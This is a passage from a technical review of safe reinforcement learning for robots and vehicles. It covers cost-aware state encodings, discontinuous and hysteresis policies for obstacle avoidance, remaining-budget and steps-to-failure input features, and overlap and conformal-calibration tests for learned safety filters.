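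Subtracting a penalty from the reward doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the agent maximises r − 2c, where r is the reward and c is the cost, a step with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1 scores 0, the same as a step with neither. Many algorithms also change the penalty's weight during training, so an encoding that separates two states under one weight may merge them under another.

Reward carries some information about safety if a crash prevents the robot from finishing its task, but the signal can be faint. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a target 300 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. A state from which a crash is certain then differs in value by only about 0.05 from one where the robot can still reach the target. If their encodings are also 0.05 apart, a cost critic needs a slope of 20 to separate them. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations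 in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes how the metric compares rewards and can distinguish some states that a conventional version can't, but it has no separate term for cost.

A more direct solution is to put the cost into the metric:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ max(|r(s, a) − r(t, a)|, |c(s, a) − c(t, a)|) + γW(s, t, a) ]

The argument that Le Lan and colleagues use for reward then applies to cost, so the lowest achievable cost after any action also differs by at most d. The two corridors are now at least a discounted cost of 1 apart when the robot is about to enter the reserved area. An encoder is guaranteed to keep them apart only if it reproduces the extended metric. The experiments of Le Lan and colleagues contained no costs, so they don't show how well a learned encoder would do this. In world models, designers can also pursue this separation by adding safety labels to the training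 loss, one of three designs that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares.

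## Can smoothness stand in the way of safety?

A smooth policy can cause collisions that the agent could have avoided. *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zou, Lyu et al., 2024) illustrates this with a vehicle that approaches an obstacle in the middle of a road and can't stop in time. The vehicle should steer left if it is on the left half of the road and right if it is on the right half. If the steering angle changes continuously with the vehicle's position, there must be a position in between where the vehicle steers straight ahead and hits the obstacle.

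### Why a continuous policy must fail somewhere

Suppose the vehicle always moves forward at 1 m/s and can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. The obstacle blocks the middle 1 m of a 4 m road, including an allowance for the vehicle's own width. When the obstacle is 1 m ahead, the vehicle can pass on the left unless it is more than 0.5 m right of the centre, and on the right unless it is more than 0.5 m left of it. The vehicle can therefore get past from any position, but from 2 m left of the centre it can only pass on the left, and from 2 m right it can only pass on the right.

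The proof has to cover the vehicle's whole path, because a vehicle that steers straight ahead for a moment may still turn later and avoid a crash. If the policy and the vehicle's motion both have finite Lipschitz constants, the vehicle's sideways position when it reaches the obstacle changes continuously with its starting position. The leftmost vehicle arrives at least 1 m left of the obstacle's centre and the rightmost at least 1 m right of it, so some vehicle that starts between them must arrive at the centre.

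If the obstacle is 3 m ahead, this argument no longer applies. Even the rightmost vehicle has time to reach the left side, so a continuous policy can safely send every vehicle left, although some take a detour. The first theorem of Zou and colleagues concerns such cases. If the best paths pass an obstacle on both sides, a continuous policy may be unable to reproduce them and therefore earn a lower reward.

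Their second theorem rules out a safe continuous policy when the possible starting states include a loop around the obstacle, the goal region contains no such loop, and every vehicle must reach the goal by a fixed time. The reason can be pictured with a ring of vehicles around a post, joined by an elastic band. Under a continuous policy, neighbouring vehicles stay close enough that the band never breaks. Once they have all reached the goal, the band no longer encircles the post. It can't get from one position to the other without crossing the post, so at least one vehicle must hit it.

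Control theorists knew of this obstacle to continuous control before Zou and colleagues applied it to safe reinforcement learning, where policies are usually neural networks and therefore continuous. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) calls it "well known" and notes that it also affects control barrier functions.

### A small but dangerous set of starts

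The number of vehicles that crash depends on how steep the policy is. In the road example, suppose the vehicle's speed away from the centre is K times its distance from the centre, up to a limit of 1 m/s. With K = 2 per second and the obstacle 1 m ahead, the vehicle crashes if it starts within about 6.8 cm of the centre. This distance shrinks to 6 mm with K = 5 and 0.25 mm with K = 10, but it stays above zero for any finite K.

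With K = 5 and starting positions spread evenly across the road, only 0.3% of runs end in a crash. A limit on expected cost might allow that crash rate, but a state-wise constraint would not. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about average performance, finding that neural policies can approach a discontinuous optimum provided the system has zero probability of being exactly at a discontinuity when it acts.

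Zou and colleagues propose a policy whose action can jump and train it with an algorithm called MUPO. The network outputs two candidate actions, each the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, and a probability for each. In use, the vehicle takes the more probable candidate. The network's Lipschitz constant is limited to 1, so each candidate changes gradually, but the action jumps when the other candidate becomes more probable. Ordinary training tends to settle on one candidate, so MUPO adds a term that encourages the policy to cover both, and gradually reduces the term's weight to zero.

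Zou and colleagues compared MUPO with two standard algorithms that learn continuous policies, SAC and DSAC, on two simulated driving tasks. In the first, the vehicle had to go around a stationary obstacle, and in the second, it had to pass before or after a vehicle approaching from the left. From random starting positions, MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards and both seemed to satisfy the constraints. They differed when the vehicle started at the centre of the road and 1 cm to either side. MUPO steered clearly left or right, while DSAC's steering changed gradually from one start to the next, which led to a violation.

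Zou and colleagues also tested a real robot that followed a straight line at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle from the sides but hit it from a central position. With the policy that could jump, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position they tried. The failure can therefore happen outside simulation, but they don't report how often.

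### What changes with braking, randomness or memory?

A continuous policy can be safe if the vehicle can stop in front of the obstacle, but the vehicle may never reach its goal. This doesn't contradict the second theorem, which requires every vehicle to arrive by a fixed time. In *MultiHyRL* (De Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024), a simulated vehicle that controlled its own speed with a standard continuous policy got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starting positions, even without sensor noise.

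Hand-designed controllers have the same problem. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) notes that a common navigation method based on control barrier functions can create unwanted resting points, so at best it reaches the goal from almost every starting position. The exceptions may be rare, but arbitrarily small adversarial disturbances can make a continuously controlled vehicle settle away from its target, as *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) points out.

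Braking isn't always a safe middle option. In Zou and colleagues' second driving task, the vehicle had to either accelerate to pass first or brake to let the other vehicle pass. Near the point where the better choice changes, a continuous policy neither accelerates nor brakes hard enough.

A random policy can avoid the crash even if its probabilities change continuously with position. Suppose the vehicle in the road example chooses between full left and full right every 0.1 seconds. The chance of choosing left rises steadily from 0 at 5 cm right of the centre to 1 at 5 cm left of it. Either choice moves the vehicle 10 cm, which takes it out of this 10 cm band, and it then keeps moving the same way and passes safely. *Discretization error from regularized Reinforcement Learning to continuous-time stochastic control* (2026) gives a related example from temperature control, in which the best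 deterministic policy jumps but its randomised counterpart is continuous as a probability distribution.

Only some kinds of randomness help. A single bell-shaped distribution centred on "straight ahead" mostly produces small movements that partly cancel out. In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), agents started midway between symmetric goals. A policy with such a distribution barely moved, while one that could favour several separate actions headed for one of the goals.

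Random choices also don't protect the vehicle from sensor errors. In the road example, a vehicle 6 cm left of the centre should keep left, but if its sensor places it 12 cm too far right, it will steer right. Repeated errors could keep it near the centre until it crashes. To ignore such readings, the vehicle needs to remember which side it has chosen.

### Adding a bit for the chosen side

An encoding can supply this memory as an extra input, such as a bit b that is 1 for left and −1 for right. The policy "move left at b metres per second" is continuous in b, with a slope of only 1, but it can produce opposite actions at the same position. The theorems of Zou and colleagues don't rule this out, because they cover only policies whose action depends continuously on the physical state alone.

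If the bit only records which side of the centre the latest reading falls on, noise near the centre can flip it repeatedly, causing the same chattering that occurs at other jumps. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) reports a simulated crash caused this way. The vehicle moved forward at a fixed speed and chose from five steering commands, so its policy could already jump. With position errors of up to 0.1 units, it passed the obstacle when it started 0.15 units to either side of the centre, but hit the obstacle when it started at the centre.

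Their method, HyRL, adds hysteresis. It first trains an ordinary policy and finds the positions where a small change sends the vehicle around the other side of the obstacle. It then divides the states into two regions that overlap at those positions and trains a separate policy for each, so neither policy has to learn a jump. A stored bit selects the policy and changes only when the vehicle leaves the current policy's region. With the same noise, the vehicle passed the obstacle from all five starting positions they tested, regardless of the bit's initial value.

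De Priester and colleagues require the overlap to be wider than the expected noise, and theirs was at least 0.11 units wide. A stricter rule is safer if errors can reach ε in either direction. Two readings of the same position can then differ by 2ε, so only an overlap wider than 2ε rules out repeated switching at one spot.

The overlap must also lie where the vehicle can still pass on either side. In the road example, this area is 1 m wide when the obstacle is 1 m ahead, but only 20 cm wide at 0.6 m, and it disappears at 0.5 m. With errors of up to 10 cm, the vehicle must choose a side before it comes within 0.6 m of the obstacle and then keep to it.

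MultiHyRL extends the method to several obstacles by storing a second variable for the obstacle the vehicle is avoiding. De Priester and colleagues tested it with eight and ten obstacles, without noise and with three combinations of position and heading errors. The vehicle reached its target from every starting position they tested, while the ordinary policy often got stuck when there was noise. The stored choice sometimes made paths slightly longer. The method assumes that obstacles are far enough apart that the vehicle sees only one at a time.

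By contrast, a bit without hysteresis can make performance worse even when it is always correct. In *SAC-MoE* (2025), a simulated car switched between two policies, each trained for one type of vehicle dynamics. Although the car always received the correct type, it got stuck oscillating at the boundary between the two types and earned less reward than one of the policies did alone.

The stored choice can also be one of several openings between obstacles. In *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the possible passages from a 3 m by 3 m local map. One network selected a passage, using its previous choice as an input, and another turned the selected passage into a movement. The table gives the percentage of successful simulated runs.

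| Method | Obstacle counts seen in training | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four learning methods without the passages | 43% | 20% |
| Fixed rule that uses the passages but has no memory | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| Learned choice with the previous passage as input | 96.5% | 95.2% |

The learned policy also switched passages less often than the fixed rule. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the fixed rule had neither memory nor learning. The network receives its previous choice only as an input, so noise can still make it switch, whereas HyRL's overlap prevents switching until the vehicle has moved far enough.

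### Why the safety margin can still be smooth

A smooth safety margin doesn't require a smooth policy. In the road example, let y be the vehicle's distance left of the centre and D its distance from the obstacle. The best clearance it can achieve is y + D − 0.5 on the left and −y + D − 0.5 on the right. The safety value is the larger of the two:

V = |y| + D − 0.5

This value changes continuously, by at most 1 m for each metre of y or D. The best action, however, jumps from full right to full left at y = 0. The two actions are equally good at that point, so switching between them doesn't change the value. A cost critic or safety filter can therefore use a continuous margin even if the policy has to jump.

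The same pattern is common in systems where the controls affect the motion linearly. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) derives the safest action from the slope of the value function. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in continuous time, this action sets each control to its upper or lower limit depending on the sign of the slope. When the sign changes, the control jumps from one limit to the other.

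The value V still has a kink at y = 0. Rounding it off symmetrically makes the slope across the road zero at the centre, so a filter that follows the slope has no basis for steering either way. Smaili and Berkane's guarantee for their smooth filter doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the controller can always influence the barrier function.

Feng and colleagues avoid calculating slopes. They predict the next state with each control at its two limits, compare the resulting values, and train the policy to choose the better limit. They give an example less weight in training when the two values are nearly equal. This makes training less sensitive to errors in the slope, but at the centre of the road the vehicle still needs a way to choose a side.

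### Do networks blur narrow safety boundaries?

Neural networks tend to learn slow variations in a function before rapid ones, a tendency called spectral bias. A cost critic may therefore learn that a corridor is generally dangerous long before it learns that the corridor has a safe gap 20 cm wide. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) reports that rapid variations in a value function can take exponentially more training steps to fit. *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features* (Li and Pathak, 2021) shows the effect in a small grid world, where an ordinary network's value estimates were too blurry to separate important high-value states from low-value ones.

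Both papers use Fourier features, which pass the inputs through sine or cosine functions before the rest of the network. Suppose a 10 m corridor is scaled to a range of 1. Crossing the 20 cm gap changes the scaled position x by only 0.02, but the feature sin(10πx) can change by about 0.62, so the network can detect the gap more easily. However, the feature repeats every 2 m, so the network needs other inputs to distinguish positions 2 m apart. The feature also magnifies sensor errors by up to 31 times.

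The two papers explain the benefits differently. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal argue that Fourier features help value networks learn rapid variations, while Li and Pathak mainly use them to favour slow variations and avoid fitting noise in the training targets. Mavor-Parker, Sargent and colleagues (2024) tested both designs in *Frequency and Generalization of Periodic Activation Functions in Reinforcement Learning*. Both ended up with similarly high frequencies whatever their initial frequencies, unless those were very high.

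These features often made learning faster, but they also made the network more sensitive to noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues compared them with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, on eight simulated movement tasks. Moderate observation noise shifted the Fourier representations about five times as far as the ReLU representations on average (209 against 40 on their distance measure). With this noise, agents with Fourier features earned about the same reward as ReLU agents, or less. Weight decay, which discourages large network weights, reduced the sensitivity, but ReLU networks with weight decay still did at least as well.

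These experiments measured reward, so they don't show whether Fourier features make safety boundaries more accurate. Bansal and Tomlin measured boundary accuracy directly for a related method, which uses sine activation functions throughout the network and trains it on the equation that defines the safety value. In a simulated pursuit between two vehicles, the learned set of unsafe states had a volume error of 0.43% relative to a reference solution. Networks that instead used ReLU or one of two other common activation functions had about ten times the mean squared error.

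This advantage may depend on the training method, which needs accurate slopes as well as accurate values. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) finds that sine functions capture slopes better but make training harder, and proposes combining them with ReLU for a nine-dimensional collision problem. Feng and colleagues also note that sinusoidal networks can represent slopes more accurately, but often make training unstable and become harder to use as networks grow. Bansal and Tomlin compared activation functions by their errors in the safety value and the unsafe set, but did not measure how many collisions those errors would cause.

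## Which added features help an agent find the boundary?

An added feature can either supply information the observation lacks or restate what it already contains in a form that is easier to learn from. If a braking robot observes only its distance to a wall, a speed reading supplies missing information. If it already observes distance and speed, its stopping distance is a restatement, because the robot could calculate it. The bouncing ball's energy, which made a much smaller shield possible, is also a restatement.

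An added feature can separate states that share an observation only if it supplies information the observation lacks. A feature that restates what is already in the observation leaves those states indistinguishable, so it can't make an unlearnable boundary learnable, but it can help the agent find a learnable boundary sooner.

### Why spent cost matters under a strict budget

Suppose a robot may incur a total cost of at most 10 in each run. In two runs it reaches the same junction at the same speed, but it has incurred a cost of 2 in the first and 9 in the second. From there, a shortcut through a hazard adds 4 to the total and a longer route adds nothing. The shortcut would bring the totals to 6 and 13, so the robot can take it only in the first run without exceeding the limit.

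If the robot observes only its position and speed, it must act the same way in both runs. To be sure of staying within the budget, it has to take the longer route every time, even with 8 units left. If it also observes the remaining budget, it can take the shortcut whenever at least 4 units remain.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add this feature to any task with a cost budget. The remaining budget q starts at the full budget b and changes after each step's cost c:

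q₀ = b,  qₜ₊₁ = (qₜ − cₜ)/γ

Dividing by the discount factor γ adjusts for later costs counting less. In the experiments, γ was 1, so the update was plain subtraction, and the budget was scaled to start at 1. The method also changes the objective so that once q falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead of its normal reward.

They prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal policy for this modified task needs only the current state and the remaining budget. With an infinite penalty, any optimal policy whose expected penalty is finite stays within the budget with probability 1. Training must use a finite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate in practice. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for budgets that the agent must respect at every moment. Policies based on the state alone are insufficient, but an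 agent that also records its accumulated cost can use ordinary learning algorithms.

### What happens without the budget reading?

Sootla and colleagues tested the feature by removing it from an agent that had to balance a double pendulum with a budget of 40. The agent stayed well below the budget but performed much worse at the task. It was too cautious in the same way as an agent that takes the longer route at the junction with 8 units left.

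Removing the feature had little effect when the agent had to swing up a single pendulum. Every run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at the same point in different runs. The feature matters when runs with different past costs reach the same state, so a test with nearly identical starts may not reveal its value.

Information about a danger helps only if the agent has an incentive to act on it. An agent that had the budget reading but no penalty behaved much like one trained without any safety constraint. Hao's robot arm still collided often when it received the pillars' positions but no stronger incentive to avoid them.

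The complete method controlled the cost of individual runs much better than algorithms that limit average cost. On a simulated reaching task with a budget of 10, a common algorithm of this kind, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), had an average cost of 9.95, but at least a tenth of its runs had costs of 11.69 or more. With the budget reading and penalty, the average was 4.51 and 99% of runs had costs of 9.12 or less, with a small loss in task performance. The two methods are designed for different goals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budget reading.

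Because the budget is an input, one policy can also work for several budgets. Agents trained with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only with a budget of 60.

### Does an average-cost limit need the feature?

An average-cost limit doesn't generally require the agent to observe its past costs. If the two runs at the junction are equally common, always taking the shortcut gives an average cost of 9.5, which satisfies an average limit of 10.

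Suppose the shortcut adds 6 to the cost instead. Always taking it would give an average cost of 11.5, while taking it 75% of the time would give exactly 10. An agent that observes the cost so far could take the shortcut in every low-cost run and half of the high-cost ones, which is also 75% overall. The average cost and the time saved would be the same, because each use of the shortcut adds the same amount to the average whatever happened earlier.

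The feature may still make such a policy easier to learn. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents under average-cost limits with and without the remaining budget as an input. On the single pendulum, the agent with the feature almost never exceeded its average limit, while the one without it had trouble learning at all. Both agents used the same default settings, and the researchers acknowledge that tuning could improve the weaker one. On a navigation task with a large hazard in front of the goal, they ran training three times for each version and found that the feature made training more stable and the resulting policies safer.

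They suggest that the benefit comes from more frequent feedback. The feature gives the agent a running measure of how close it is to exceeding the budget. Otherwise, the algorithm learns only after an episode whether the agent exceeded it. Trainers can also start with a strict budget and relax it gradually. In Safety Gym, raising the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 generally reduced costs during training, with similar rewards.

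*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a feature can help learning even if the best policy doesn't need it. The paper assumes that some policy based only on the state is optimal, but its algorithm also tracks the accumulated constraint violation. Many algorithms use adjustable penalty weights, which keep changing the reward that the agent is trying to predict. Adding the accumulated violation to the state lets the penalty depend on it while the reward function stays fixed.

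For problems with finitely many states, they prove that both the total violation and the reward lost during learning grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps T. The bound for earlier efficient algorithms grew with T^(2/3). After a million steps, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Learning the number of steps to failure

A budget reading gives no warning if the first violation uses up the whole budget. When a robot hand must not drop a pen, for example, the remaining budget stays the same until the pen falls. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, suggest that this is why Sauté RL did badly in such a task, dropping the pen 9,100 times during training compared with 6,667 times for CPO.

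One added feature estimates how soon the agent will reach an unsafe state. A network called the steps-to-cost model takes the current state and outputs a probability for each number of steps from 1 to a horizon H. The last entry is the probability that the agent stays safe throughout the horizon.

The training labels come from the agent's own experience. If a car crashes at step 50, the state at step 47 gets the label 3 and the state at step 30 gets the label 20. If the episode ends without a crash, every state gets the label H. For a state s with label δ, the model minimises

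−log p_δ(s)

where p_δ(s) is the probability it gave to the correct number of steps. The agent receives the whole distribution alongside its ordinary observation. To keep this input small, the team grouped the steps into bins of four and used a horizon of 80 steps for the Safety Gym tasks and 40 for the others.

Mani and colleagues describe the model as learning from all of the agent's past experience, including experience gathered under earlier policies. In their implementation, however, new episodes replace the oldest ones once the storage is full, so the model learns only from recent experience. They chose this design because data from very old policies may have little relevance to the current one.

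The distribution can contain more information about the safety boundary than a single distance. Suppose the braking robot is moving at 2 m/s, chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and never accelerates. From 0.8 m, it hits the wall after four to six steps whatever it does. From 1.2 m, it hits the wall after six steps if it coasts, but stops in time if it brakes at once. If the training data include both behaviours, the distribution at 1.2 m assigns some probability to staying safe, while the one at 0.8 m assigns none.

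However, the labels depend on what the agent has tried. If every run from 1.2 m ended in a crash because the agent braked too late, the model would learn that a crash from there is unavoidable. The model can also miss failures beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that leads to an unsafe state. The start of the track is already unrecoverable, but the model classifies it as safe because the failure is many steps away.

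### Why the feature can reduce excessive caution

An agent that receives large penalties early in training may become too cautious to learn its task. Its network may not yet distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, so a penalty in one state lowers the estimated value of many others. The agent then explores less and gathers little of the data that could correct its estimates.

Mani and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world where an agent had to cross an island without stepping into the water. The agent received an image of the whole grid, which contained all the information it needed. After some early failures, it gave low values to every position and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out.

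They then added each cell's distance to the nearest water, which the agent could in principle have worked out from the image. The agent learned to give low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away. It explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. With the added distance, the network could link the penalties to closeness to the water instead of lowering its value estimates for every cell.

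An existing remedy for this dependence on early experience is to reset the agent's network from time to time. In a test by Mani and colleagues, resets led to many more failures and little improvement in performance.

### Returns and violations

In the main experiments, the agent had to learn the steps-to-cost model during training. The four tasks were turning a pen in a simulated hand without dropping it, driving through traffic, and Safety Gym's goal and button tasks (PointGoal1 and PointButton1).

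The table compares the results of four algorithms with and without the feature, averaged over five training runs. Performance is the percentage of successful trips for driving and the total reward per episode for the other tasks. Violations are the total number of drops for the pen, the total collision cost for driving, and the cost per 100 steps for the Safety Gym tasks. The violation figures cover all of training, so they don't show how safe the final policies were.

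| Task | Algorithm | Performance without | Performance with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | CPO | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Pen | TRPO-PID | 4,809 | 5,963 | 6,629 | 5,311 |
| Pen | Sauté RL | 3,831 | 4,094 | 9,100 | 6,316 |
| Pen | CRPO | 7,893 | 8,800 | 5,752 | 4,626 |
| Driving | CPO | 9% | 47% | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Driving | TRPO-PID | 8% | 12% | 2,471 | 2,001 |
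| Driving | Sauté RL | 8% | 15% | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| Driving | CRPO | 22% | 53% | 2,966 | 2,889 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 7.31 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| PointGoal1 | Sauté RL | 3.63 | 4.46 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| PointGoal1 | CRPO | 7.49 | 10.49 | 1.58 | 1.51 |
| PointButton1 | CPO | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-PID | 0.15 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
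| PointButton1 | Sauté RL | −1.45 | −1.01 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
| PointButton1 | CRPO | 1.47 | 3.12 | 1.58 | 1.53 |

The feature improved average performance and reduced average violations in all 16 comparisons. It reduced the number of dropped pens by 20% to 31%, but reduced the cost rate in the Safety Gym tasks by only 2% to 7%. In those tasks, it mainly helped the agents earn more reward. Results varied considerably between training runs, and many of the ranges overlap. For example, CPO's driving success rate with the feature was 47%, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

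Mani and colleagues also varied how strongly CPO prioritised safety. For a given number of failures, the agent generally performed better with the feature. Without it, the agent didn't move at all under a very strict limit on dropped pens. The feature also helped two algorithms that reuse old data. One of them, Conservative Safety Critics, blocks actions that it predicts are risky. This reduced violations but made the agent perform poorly, and adding the feature raised the agent's rewards.

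### Which parts of the feature matter?

The team compared three ways of representing safety. A single estimate of the chance of failure under the current policy did not improve CPO, probably because its cost critic already estimates nearly the same thing. A distribution over the number of steps to failure helped, even when the model learned only from the current policy's data. Training the model on data from earlier policies as well helped more, perhaps because the data covered more states and the feature changed less between policy updates.

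Finer bins worked better in the driving task. Longer horizons also helped up to about 50 steps, after which performance levelled off or fell slightly.

Mani and colleagues trained a model on the button task, then used it unchanged in the goal task, where it sped up learning. Further training on the goal task improved the results. The unchanged model also worked with cost limits other than the one used in its original training, as one would expect, since it estimates the time to a hazard rather than the chance of exceeding a particular limit.

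### Earlier tests with walking robots

Adding features doesn't always make learning easier. In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) compared observations for a simulated double pendulum and three simulated running or hopping robots. They measured reward and learning speed, not safety.

The three moving robots learned slowly from raw joint and motion sensors. Adding body height and linear velocity, which those sensors didn't measure directly, helped considerably. Most features that restated existing sensor information made less difference. Replacing joint angles with the Cartesian positions of body parts had no clear effect, although adding those positions to the raw sensors helped one robot. Ground-contact flags changed little. A history of two observations and the previous action helped slightly, especially with raw sensors.

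Adding the hopping robot's global horizontal position to its observations slowed learning substantially, while adding a clock or random numbers had little effect. The robot should hop the same way wherever it is on a flat track, but including the position makes the observations differ between otherwise identical situations. The position also changes as the robot learns to move forward, so the network may learn to treat it as a cause of success when it isn't one.

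Kim and Ha then developed a search for useful inputs. It starts with the raw sensors, adds a group of related inputs, trains an agent for a limited time, and keeps the group if performance improves. To find inputs it can remove, the search trains another agent while randomly hiding some of its inputs. It then replaces each input in turn with random values and measures the change in reward. For the hopping robot, randomising the horizontal position raised the reward from 1,051 to 1,451, while randomising the forward velocity lowered it to 529.

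The search chose linear velocity in nine of ten runs for the hopping robot and never chose contact flags. With the observations it chose, agents generally learned at least as fast as with the benchmark's standard ones, except on one robot. Using the same search for a safety-critical robot would be risky, because an input that matters only near a rare hazard may have almost no effect on average reward. The search could remove that input and leave the agent unable to detect the hazard. A safer version would also have to count violations and test enough dangerous situations for the input to matter.

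### Positions, maps and camera images

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, trained agents to reach a destination in a grid world while hitting no more than a set number of obstacles, either one or five. Some agents received only their position, as a one-hot vector with a 1 for the occupied cell and a 0 for every other cell. Others received a colour image of the whole grid. The team's method performed better with the image, and they attribute this to the image's extra information.

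The map supplies missing information if the obstacles move between episodes, because nothing else shows where they are. If they stay in the same cells, the agent can learn their locations from its position and past costs. The map may also help because the one-hot vector puts every pair of cells equally far apart, so a collision in one cell does little to raise the network's estimate of danger in neighboring cells. The experiment can't separate these explanations from each other or from the effect of network design, since it used a small fully connected network for positions and a larger convolutional one for images.

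Camera images lack the advantage of a complete map. In *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained agents in Safety Gym using images from a single front camera. They consider some violations unavoidable in this setting, partly because the camera shows only part of the robot's surroundings.

Mani and colleagues tested whether their feature helps with such images. In PointGoal1, CPO's cost per 100 steps was 1.61 with lidar, 1.91 with depth images and 2.00 with colour images. Adding the steps-to-cost model reduced these rates to 1.49, 1.66 and 1.70, or by about 7%, 13% and 15%. They report larger reductions of 20% to 30%, apparently because they count only the cost above the permitted rate. Rewards rose by a factor of 1.8 with lidar and 3.2 with colour images, so the feature helped most where the observation was hardest to interpret.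 Colour images with the feature still had a slightly higher average cost rate than lidar without it, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

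## How can an encoding be tested before it is trusted?

A designer can test an encoding by counting how often it groups safe and unsafe actions together in recorded data. This works even for camera images, but the result depends on the data and how finely the designer divides them. For systems with few state variables, the designer can also compare the learned boundary with an exact one, or run the controller on every input it can receive.

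### Counting safe actions that share a cell with a hazard

A fiber defect is the largest drop in safety among states that share an observation. Calculating it requires the true state and a margin function, and a robot that works from images usually has neither. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian propose a measure that needs only logged transitions with a safety label. They label a transition a hazard if the action causes a failure, or if a fixed backup policy, such as braking, can't prevent one afterwards. They label all other transitions safe.

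A learned encoder gives almost every image a slightly different latent, so two logged transitions almost never share one exactly. The test therefore groups similar latents into clusters and similar actions into bins, and each combination of cluster and bin is a cell. The cell has to include the action because braking may be safe in a state where accelerating isn't. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

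Suppose a log contains 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 0 | 10 |

Cells B and C contain both safe and hazardous transitions, so the overlap is (30 + 20)/100, or 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse B, C and D to avoid accepting any logged hazard, and it then also refuses 50 safe transitions.

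The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no logged hazard must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe transitions in it. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

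A single hazard or wrong label can change the overlap considerably. If the filter in the example accepted cell B, it would miss one hazard in 20 but reject only 20% of the safe transitions instead of 50%.

The overlap also depends on the number of cells. With one cell, it is 100% for any encoder. If every transition has its own cell, it is zero, even for an encoder that outputs random numbers. Overlaps are therefore comparable only between encoders tested on the same data with the same number of cells.

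### Why calibration limits missed hazards but not refusals

Most learned filters give each pair of latent and action a danger score, rather than making one decision per cell, and refuse the action if the score reaches a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from hazards that were not used to train the encoder or the scoring function.

Suppose the designer has n such hazards and wants the filter to accept at most a fraction δ of new ones. The threshold is the k-th lowest score among the n hazards, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 598 hazards and a limit of 2%, k is 11. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the new hazard only if its score is among the lowest 11, so the probability of acceptance is 11/599, or about 1.8%.

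A 2% limit on missed hazards requires only 49 hazards, since k must be at least 1. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a driver warning system and a robot that grasps objects in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. They also observed few false alarms, but the method guarantees only the limit on missed hazards.

The argument holds whatever the quality of the encoding. If the danger scores were random numbers, the filter would still accept only about 2% of hazards, but it would also accept only about 2% of safe actions. A poor encoding therefore makes the filter refuse more safe actions. When Kim and colleagues calibrated two filters for pouring from an opaque bottle, the filter with touch could allow movements with a predicted spill probability of up to 24%. The camera-only filter had to refuse anything above 2%, because it had assigned low probabilities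 to many movements that caused spills.

The guarantee applies to each hazardous action, not to a whole run. If a planner proposed 30 hazardous actions and the filter's errors were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 45%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a threshold that is too loose. Finally, new hazards must resemble the calibration hazards, and they may not if the robot encounters unfamiliar situations.

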